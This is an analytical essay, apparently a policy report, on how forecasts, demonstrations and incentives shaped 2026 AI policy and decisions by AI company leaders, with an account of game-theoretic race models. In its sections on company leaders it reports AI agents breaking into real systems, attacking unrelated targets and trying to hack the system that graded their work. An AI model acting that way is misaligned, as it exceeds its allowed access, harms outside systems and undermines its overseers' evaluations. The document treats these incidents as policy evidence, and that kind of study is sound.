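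But officials also needed a forecast to see why Mythos mattered. Anthropic was keeping the model away from criminals, so the immediate danger was limited. Jack Clark, the company's policy chief, predicted in April that other companies would have similar systems within a few months, and that Chinese models anyone could download would follow a year to 18 months later. Mythos made his prediction easier to believe. If officials had expected Anthropic to remain the only company with such a system, they would have had much less reason to write a policy for the whole industry.

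Mythos's abilities cannot explain why the order collapsed on 21 May, since the model was just as capable then as on 2 June. Sacks accepted that the danger was real, but in the five-step chain at the start of this report, believing the evidence did not change his decision to oppose the order. Officials who agreed about Mythos wanted very different policies. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026) describes one camp that wanted light rules, another around Wiles and Bessent that wanted voluntary review, and a third at the Pentagon that wanted tighter restrictions.

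There is less evidence that forecasts had already made officials receptive. Vance had read *AI 2027* a year earlier, which may have helped him grasp the briefing quickly. But the administration issued its order against state AI rules seven months after he mentioned reading it, and reporters trace his later concern to the briefing. Bessent and Wiles did more than Vance to get the June order signed, and neither has any known connection to *AI 2027*. According to Semafor, the order's opponents had allies on Vance's own staff.

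The order's contents also count against this explanation, because they do not mention AI with hidden goals, the main danger in *AI 2027*. Association with forecasters may even have hurt the order, since one source dismissed it to Axios as "just something doomers wanted". Forecasts could still have had an influence that nobody reported.

The 12-day delay between the cancelled signing and the actual one was political. Wiles and Bessent revived the order with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Executives at several of the largest AI companies also told the White House that it could not put off a decision forever. WIRED reports that Trump approved the order once he felt enough of the industry accepted a 30-day period.

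Bessent was an effective messenger partly because the danger fell within his job. He was worried about banks, and the companies that run critical infrastructure trusted him as a "sober actor", according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. Wiles, who did not usually deal with AI policy, listened to him. But Bessent also clashed with Cairncross over who should lead the response and how fast it should move (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026, *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*). The Treasury ended up in charge of the clearinghouse, although much of the government's cyber expertise is in other departments.

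However, Bessent and Wiles already held their posts in 2025, so their presence cannot explain why the policy changed in 2026. Public opinion does not explain the order's contents either. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release and 87% wanted it to have the power to block dangerous ones (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). The order Trump signed made testing voluntary and gave the government no power to block a release.

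The most plausible account is that Mythos forced the White House to consider a policy, and politics determined how weak it would be. Forecasts probably mattered less. This is only one case, though, and much of the inside story comes from unnamed officials who may have exaggerated their own side's importance.

### Should tools test AI systems instead of predicting them?

Officials had good reason to doubt Anthropic's claims, because a frightening announcement could bring the company attention and influence. Sacks said he always asked whether its warnings were "a tactic". Another official complained that the company was using Mythos to "find friendly ears in the government".

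Governments can answer that doubt by testing a model themselves, because an official who distrusts Anthropic may still believe an agency such as the NSA. Britain's AI Security Institute evaluated Mythos and found it a "step up" from earlier models. The NSA used it to look for flaws in Microsoft's products, and heise's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* reports that American banks were testing it too.

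It is less clear whether these tests changed anyone's mind. Vance and Bessent were questioning company heads before the announcement, and Bessent met the bank chiefs on the day it came out. They seem to have acted on what others told them about the model. This is therefore good evidence that officials respond to a credible report of what an AI system has done, but weak evidence that they need to run the test themselves.

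A tool could still make such reports more credible and more relevant. Suppose a minister responsible for hospitals is deciding on a testing rule. Their staff could build 50 isolated copies of hospital computer networks and let the new model attack them. "It broke into 45 of our 50 copies" would be much harder to dismiss than a company's press release. The number of attempts matters because a video of one successful attack would look the same whether the model had succeeded 45 times or once.

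Even if a test shows that a model can break into a hospital's computers, the minister would still need forecasts of how soon criminals will have a similar model and whether a testing rule would cut the chance of a major attack from 8% to 3%. A good tool would show the test result and the forecasts together.

Some dangers are also much easier to demonstrate than others. A hacking test on an isolated network is quick and fairly safe, and everyone can see whether the attack worked. Nobody can safely demonstrate an engineered pandemic or an AI system taking control from humans, and mass unemployment would take years to observe. Officials who respond only to demonstrations will tend to prepare for hacking and neglect the other dangers, which is roughly what the June order does.

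### The price of waiting for a demonstration

The order came eight weeks after the Mythos announcement, and the voluntary scheme took about four months to finish. OpenAI matched Mythos's abilities with GPT-5.5 in only about a month, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. The government had time to respond mainly because both companies chose to restrict their models.

A less cautious developer might not have given it that time. Suppose repairing the most important software takes 12 months, and criminals can get a model like Mythos 15 months after its first demonstration. A government that starts work on the day of the demonstration will finish three months before criminals get the model. But if the first developer lets anyone download the model immediately, important software will remain exposed for up to a year. If the government had started six months earlier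 because of a forecast, that period would be half as long.

Acting on forecasts also means spending money on some dangers that will never arrive. If preparing costs $100 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage, it breaks even when the danger has a 10% chance of arriving. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' average forecast for the AI advances that later happened was just below 10%, and the experts' was well above it. A minister who received similar figures for a new danger would prepare based on the experts' forecast but narrowly decide against it based on the superforecasters'.

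Cheaper preparations are easier to justify. A $10 million testing team that could prevent the same damage would be worth funding if the chance of that damage were above 1%. The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute, a preparation of this kind, before any model had shown abilities like those of Mythos. The Trump administration renamed the institute but kept it, so an office already existed to do the testing when Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the government test their new models.

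## Do AI company leaders lack information, or the incentive to act on it?

The US government had time to respond to Claude Mythos Preview mainly because Anthropic chose to hold the model back. The heads of frontier AI companies often make such choices before any official hears about a model, so helping them decide well could matter more than helping ministers. But these company heads see their own models first and employ many of the people who study the dangers. Giving them a forecasting tool will achieve little if they already know what it could show them.

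### The case that leaders already know enough

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three companies have since trained far more capable models. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published another long warning. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommended it more for its remedies than for its account of the risks. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Critics cited that decision in a November statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*).

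On this view, leaders keep going because stopping would be ruinous. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that the company had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its revenue that quarter was $17 billion. At that rate the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue, so Anthropic can meet them only by growing quickly, which probably requires better models. It also has new shareholders to satisfy. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company's stock market debut on 19 November followed a share offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record.

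Governments add to the pressure. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown in September, President Trump replied that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" while it led China, as Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

A leader can also think the danger is large and still have a coherent reason to keep building. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, set out the arithmetic. Suppose a leader thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if their own company builds it first, and a 60% chance if a rival does. If the company stops alone, the chance of a good outcome falls to 60%. If a reasoning tool convinced the leader that the first figure should be 70%, the decision would not change, because 70% is still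 better than 60%. But if a joint slowdown would raise the chance to 90%, the leader should want one. Such a leader would keep building while signing warnings and asking governments to slow everyone down, which is roughly what several leaders have done.

### The case that they are still guessing

A company leader can know that AI might one day cause a catastrophe without knowing when, or whether the company's next model is dangerous. Someone who signed the 2023 statement expecting dangerous systems in 15 years could have kept building for several years without contradicting themselves. Amodei (2026) says something similar about his own views in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that period were too weak to show how a capable AI agent might deceive people or attack computers.

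Company heads would want good forecasts of AI progress even if they cared nothing about safety, because they have to decide how much computing power to buy. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei predicted that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" was only a few years away. The interview also covered whether Anthropic was buying too little computing power, given that prediction. A company that buys too little may fall behind, and one that buys too much may be unable to pay if customers arrive a year late.

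AI company leaders also know less about their own models than outsiders might assume. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems. The company had told the models they were in an offline simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, from January, which the first search missed. Staff discovered it only in August, after assembling more records to share with the outside evaluator METR. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

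For about seven months, Anthropic's leaders did not know that one of their models had broken into somebody else's system, even though the evidence was in the company's own files. An AI tool that searched those files every day might have found it in January, and would be more useful to a company head than another estimate of the chance of extinction.

Leaders are also unsure how close their rivals are. A six-week delay would erase a three-week lead but not a ten-month one, and each company hides much of the evidence the others would need to judge the gap.

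### What prompted the calls to slow down

Amodei's September essay is the best direct testimony that information changed a leader's mind. He wrote that two things had convinced him. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). The other was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

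Both of Amodei's reasons concerned things he could not have known in 2023, but his incentives had also changed. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI research. Amodei used the same phrase for his plan. His essay appeared days after an Anthropic employee resigned over safety, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026).

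*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it. A general slowdown would help the leading company stay ahead. But that advantage doesn't explain why Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, whose companies were further behind, also supported the call, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. They gave up little by supporting it at the time, so their support is only modest evidence that they shared Amodei's concern.

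The plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed to taking only the first on its own. The company would give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so they could check whether it kept its safety promises. The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the third was to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

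The second step soon faced a legal challenge. Six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) found that most of the antitrust experts the Chamber asked opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to issue guidance.

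The suit is only an allegation, and a company that slows down by itself has no agreement to defend. But the suit makes a joint slowdown legally riskier, and that is the one option a leader who fears losing the race would prefer. A better forecast of AI's dangers would not reduce that risk, but clear guidance from regulators might.

In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. It would also limit how quickly companies could use each new model to build the next, and let the government block training that outpaced safety. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably it does what people intend). According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic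 CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the company would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

The wait Amodei proposed for the law was perhaps 60 to 90 days. The difference is a rough measure of the incentive problem. He thinks everyone should wait two or three months, but his company will wait only two weeks when its rivals may not wait at all. (He did call the shorter wait an experiment and a first step, so he may extend it.)

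Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered the offer hopelessly inadequate. Häggström optimistically assumed that rapid self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude to reach extreme levels of ability. Six waits of 14 days would add only 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

### What did METR add?

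Between August and October, METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Its staff examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They estimated that progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed, and the AI Futures Project used this estimate in its November forecasts. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times if they included other companies' models.

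METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) left open anything from a slight acceleration to a dramatic one, so nobody at Anthropic could have been sure how fast the company was moving. It notes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. This supports the view that leaders lack information, but it also shows the limits of collecting more, because METR had far better access than an ordinary forecasting tool would have.

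METR's findings probably did not surprise Amodei, who had written in September that progress had accelerated sharply. They differed more from what Anthropic had told the public. In August the company reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a confidential version of the report that was more hesitant. Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but the company added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

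The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a warning threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

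METR published both documents on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace and on what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A company applied its own safety rule based on a prediction, which is unusually close to what supporters of forecasting want.

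The timing suggests that outside scrutiny helped, but Anthropic may also have been candid in the filing because a company that misleads investors before selling them shares can face expensive lawsuits. If so, information and incentives both contributed.

METR had already concluded, in its May review of the February risk report, that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim about automated research. The company had relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought revealed little about overall risk, because of its small sample and how the questions were framed.

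Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its models pursuing goals of their own was probably low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a greater danger. If they are right, Anthropic's leaders might not notice when their models became dangerous, even if they were willing to act.

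### Has any leader paid a price alone?

If leaders mainly lack information, new evidence should sometimes lead one of them to make a real sacrifice before rivals do. If incentives strongly constrain them, new evidence should lead to warnings and proposals, but no real sacrifice until everyone acts together. The main cases from 2026 offer mixed evidence about which explanation is right.

| Decision | New evidence | Cost | Did rivals do the same? |
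|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos from the public (April) | Its own tests of the model | Lost sales | OpenAI later restricted a similar model |
| OpenAI halts training (summer) | Its agents attacked Hugging Face | Lost training time | Apparently not |
| OpenAI halts training again (September) | More misbehaviour by its models | 11 days | Apparently not |
| Anthropic delays training its next model (November) | Faster progress, but no incident | At least six weeks | OpenAI had already paused twice |

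OpenAI's halts are good evidence that a company will sometimes stop training without waiting for others. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company also moved resources into safety work after the first halt. Accounts of the second halt differ slightly. Condon links it to agents that had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites, while Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes it to a research model that exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October after 11 days.

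However, these incidents not only informed OpenAI's leaders but also made it riskier to continue, because another attack could have brought lawsuits, new laws or the loss of government customers. A forecast of the same attack would have given the company the information without the public embarrassment. As with Mythos and the White House, it is much easier to find an event that changed a decision than a prediction that did.

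Anthropic's six-week delay is therefore a more interesting test. Amodei wrote that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused it. The company wanted better safeguards for the next model. This is the clearest case so far of a leader accepting a delay because of an expected danger. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, the delay would use up almost half of it.

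It is harder to know how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished the first stage of training some new models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another thought an employee would probably expose a fake pause. A third argued that Anthropic was doing more than delaying, because it was also moving many researchers from making models more capable to making them safer. The evaluators inside Anthropic could settle much of this by checking what the training schedule had been before the decision, and whether the computing power went to safety work or to a different model.

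Investors did not seem worried. Ortutay reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors may have thought the delay would cost the company little, or that customers would pay more to a company with a reputation for caution. Newly listed shares can also move sharply for other reasons, but the rise counts against the claim that shareholders will punish any sign of restraint.

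Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that it doesn't always do so and that outside pressure sometimes forces it to act. A company can also be more cautious in its own lab than in its lobbying. In October, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* criticised a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal AI law because it would have overridden so many state laws. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

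The record suggests that new evidence can persuade a leader to accept a delay of days or weeks without waiting for rivals to do the same, but no leader has accepted a delay of a year. Tools that warn of a problem could therefore improve many smaller decisions, such as when to pause a training run, but a much longer halt would probably require a change in incentives as well.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

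OpenAI's November proposal fits the same pattern. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki suggested limits on AI development based on a shared measure. A week later, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, developed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that AI companies would agree on how far their systems could exceed human ability, and would have to show they had adequate safeguards before each increase.

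Pachocki's suggested measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is roughly as uncertain about the next word as someone choosing between eight equally likely words, so a lower figure is better. In December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and would be easy to manipulate.

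The limits depend on an agreement, so OpenAI can support them and give up nothing until its rivals sign. The proposal could still be sincere, since a worried leader in a race should suggest exactly that. If companies did agree to stop at a certain perplexity, they would also need better forecasts of what a model at that level could do, such as whether it could design a pathogen, and of which safeguards would contain it.

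### When incentives shape what leaders believe

The two explanations are connected because people's interests also affect what they accept as true. Motivated belief is the tendency to demand less evidence for a welcome conclusion than for an unwelcome one. In an experiment reported in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave participants the same legal case, assigned each to act for one side, and asked them to predict what a judge would award. Those acting for the injured person predicted a larger award than those on the other side, even though accurate predictions earned a bonus. The gap was much smaller when participants learned which side they were on only after reading the evidence.

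The argument for staying in the race, with its 80% and 60% figures, depends on a leader believing that their own company is safer than its rivals. Leaders make this judgment knowing which company is theirs, and if the heads of three companies each believe theirs is the safest, at least two of them are wrong. If a reasoning tool showed that one of them was wrong, that leader would have a strong motive to doubt the result.

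This makes the decision to continue hard to interpret. Amodei wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That is a commitment to respond to information, but he did not say what evidence would change his mind, and the people who would judge that evidence have a lot to lose by stopping.

Anthropic's public statement that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research may be an example of motivated belief, or an honest judgement that the speedup fell slightly short of that. Telling which would take a pattern across several close judgements. If an unbiased company made ten such judgements, each independent of the others, about five should favour it, and nine or more would do so only about 1% of the time. Outside evaluators could run this test if they were able to see and record every such judgement.

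Companies can limit the problem by deciding what they will do before they know the result. A leader could promise to delay the next model if two out of three outside evaluators put the chance of a serious escape above 5%. Anthropic's warning threshold already works somewhat like this. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) both updated that threshold and judged whether the company had reached it. The change may well have been an improvement, but a threshold restrains a company much less if the company can move it and also take the measurement.

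### Who else could use the tools?

If leaders have strong reasons to disbelieve bad news, it may be better to give the tools to people with different incentives. Staff are a promising group because they can see evidence that outsiders cannot, and companies compete hard to hire them. Amodei writes that he tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic. After a few recruits do this, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. If that is right, a trusted comparison of companies' safety records could change leaders' incentives without having to persuade them. Mowshowitz worries that some applicants may praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would exaggerate the practice's importance.

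Many employees also own shares or hope to, so they have a financial reason to believe that everything is fine. Those most worried by a forecast may resign, as one did in September, leaving colleagues who worry less.

Boards have the formal power to replace a chief executive, but may find it hard to use. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, after most of the company's staff threatened to leave. A board that gets all its information from the chief executive would struggle to challenge them. If it had its own forecasts, and evaluators who reported to it directly, it could at least ask better questions and explain its decisions to staff.

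Of these groups, only regulators can make every company in a country slow down together. They can also turn information into an incentive, for example by making a company pay for harm that a credible forecast had warned it about. Karpf concludes that the industry should not set its own pace, and Amodei's proposed law would also transfer some of that power to government. But governments are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

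Regulators also need access to the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the material METR found most informative, because it could have helped other companies develop AI faster. A minister who read only the public version would learn that progress had roughly doubled, but could not check the claim or use a forecasting tool to estimate what might happen next. A law could require companies to show the full version in confidence to regulators, who could then act on it without the details reaching rivals.

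## Could better information make an AI race more dangerous?

On average, free information cannot hurt a rational person who chooses alone. But AI companies and governments react to one another. If two rivals learn from a tool that they are almost level, each may cut its safety work to get ahead. Two mathematical models of technology races show when this could happen. Supporters of AI reasoning tools reasonably reply that some tools could also help rivals agree to stop racing.

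### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Their model has four steps:

1. Each team receives a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The highest score wins.
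4. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works properly. A level of 0.8 means a 20% chance of a disaster that hurts everyone.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", which runs from 0 to 1. A team with zero enmity doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

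Suppose there are two teams, the maximum capability is 2, and enmity is 1. One team has a capability of 1.6 and the other 1.2.

If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, each has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety by 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by half a percentage point. It would also add one percentage point of disaster risk in the half of cases where the team wins anyway. The gain and loss cancel out, so neither team benefits from reducing safety. Both choose complete safety, and there is no disaster.

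If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team has less reason to be careful, because it will probably lose anyway. Each team's best choice is a safety level equal to half its capability, which is 0.8 for the stronger team and 0.6 for the weaker one. The stronger team wins, and its safety level of 0.8 leaves a 20% chance of disaster.

If both teams know both capabilities, the weaker team can score 1.2 by abandoning safety altogether. It loses nothing by doing so, because it considers defeat as bad as disaster. To win, the stronger team has to cut its own safety level to 0.4, which also gives it a score of 1.2, and the model awards ties to the stronger team. The chance of disaster is now 60%.

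A wide gap has the opposite effect. If the teams' capabilities are 1.8 and 0.6, the weaker team can score only 0.6 even with no precautions, while the stronger team scores 0.8 with complete safety. Once both teams know this, the stronger one can be careful and still win.

| Capabilities | Chance of disaster if nobody knows anything | If each team knows its own | If both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
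| 1.6 and 1.2 | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| 1.8 and 0.6 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Information therefore helps in some races and does harm in others. In this example it does more harm than good on average, because it makes close races so much more dangerous.

### More teams and less enmity

The formulas in the model also show how the danger changes with the number of teams, their enmity and the range of capabilities.

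| Teams | Maximum capability | Enmity | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Halving the enmity between teams cuts the danger by almost half, because each team minds losing to a rival less. With five teams, each has only a one in five chance of winning, so it has less to lose by taking risks, and even complete ignorance no longer keeps the teams safe.

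In the bottom row, where skill matters less and cutting corners matters more, teams that know only their own capability are more dangerous than teams that know everything. Adding teams can also occasionally reduce the danger. If the maximum capability is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the danger from 3% to 1.3%. This happens because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

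### When luck matters

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study a similar race between two countries but add luck:

Chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The lead is the difference between the two scores, and m is the race's "decisiveness". A lead of 0.4 gives a country a 60% chance of winning if m is 1, a 92% chance if m is 6, and near certainty if m is 20.

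More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety is more likely to win the race. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. In the main example, where the countries are very hostile, the race is safer when they know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, but only if decisiveness (m) is below about 6. Above that, openness makes the race more dangerous. As in the earlier model, having no country know even its own capability is never worse than having each know only its own.

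Disclosure is therefore most likely to reduce risk when one side is far behind or luck plays a large part, and most likely to increase risk when hostile rivals are close together and a small lead will decide the winner.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with four historical cases.

| | Rivals far apart | Rivals close together |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities secret | 1950s missile race: high risk | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk |
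| Capabilities public | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk | Space race: high risk |

In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force already believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four long-range missiles, compared with 40 of its own. Honest disclosure might have prevented much of the build-up. In the space race, however, disclosure sped up the competition. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik. The United States launched its own satellite within four months.

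These cases make the theory easier to understand, but they are weak tests of it. The researchers chose them as illustrations, and most show countries speeding up or spending more, which is not quite the same as cutting back on safety.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some more direct evidence. Pairs of participants raced each other, repeatedly choosing between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately, but made a winner more likely to lose everything. People chose the unsafe option more often after their rival had done so, and when they were behind.

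That fits the models, but the researchers found these patterns only after their planned hypotheses had failed, and the effect of being behind was weak in some versions of the analysis. They varied only the level of risk, not what participants knew about each other, so the experiment can't show whether secrecy would have made people more careful.

### Do the models fit the AI industry of 2026?

Both models simplify heavily, and the AI industry breaks several of their assumptions.

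| Assumption | Who makes it | The AI industry in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The race has a single finish line | Both | Several companies sell powerful models and keep replacing them |
| Only the winner can cause a disaster | Both, though Emery-Xu and colleagues later relax it | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while the race was still going on |
| Everyone knows how much danger each safety cut adds | Both | METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a greater danger |
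| Capability stays fixed during the race | Both | AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI |
| Rivals know everything about each other's capability or nothing | Both | Companies can test each other's released models, but not the ones still in development |
| The highest score always wins | Armstrong and colleagues | OpenAI matched the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview in about a month |
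| Rivals cannot make enforceable agreements | Both | Still true, though companies and governments are discussing limits |

Some of these differences make the real race more dangerous than the modeled one. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety level also affect the chance of disaster, both sides became less careful, because each side bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit.

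Complete ignorance is no longer possible either. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to it, because they knew their own resources but had no idea how hard AI would be to build. Today's companies can measure their progress and test their rivals' products, so the realistic choice is between knowing a little about rivals and knowing a lot.

Whether better information would be dangerous depends mainly on how decisive a lead would be. The leading companies are close together, and the United States and China are rivals. If a one-month lead is soon lost, as with Mythos, openness should help. But if AI takes over most AI research, a company with a small lead could use its better model to pull further ahead. That lead might then be decisive, and a tool that showed each company exactly where it stood could do serious harm.

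### Knowing the danger is different from knowing the rival

In both models, information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. A tool that shows leaders how dangerous their own AI is could have a very different effect. Neither model can capture that effect, because both assume that everyone already knows the danger.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a game in which two countries each choose between racing to build superintelligence and joining a moratorium. In a simplified version, the countries are evenly matched, and one that races alone is sure to win. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0.5 and a disaster is worth 0. A moratorium carries no risk of disaster, while racing carries a 15% chance, the figure in the paper. The table shows one country's expected payoff, and how it changes if a forecast convinces both countries that the chance is 30%.

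| What the country and its rival do | 15% chance of disaster | 30% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Both race | 0.64 | 0.53 |

At 15%, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 30%, the country should still race if its rival races, but it should pause if its rival pauses, because pausing is then worth 0.75 and racing 0.70. A convincing forecast would therefore make a joint pause stable, provided each country knew that the other had stopped. A forecast of AI's dangers can't establish whether the other country has stopped, which is Vice President Vance's question about China.

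### Tools that could change the incentives

Proponents' best answer to the race models is that AI could help rivals strike a bargain and check that everyone keeps it. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes how this might work.

The first tool would automate negotiation. Each side would explain its aims to an AI delegate, which would ask questions when it was unsure what its side wanted. The delegates would then negotiate through a neutral AI mediator, which could take confidential information from each side without sharing it. Human negotiators have time to explore only a few possible deals, but the mediator could search through thousands and propose one that both sides might accept.

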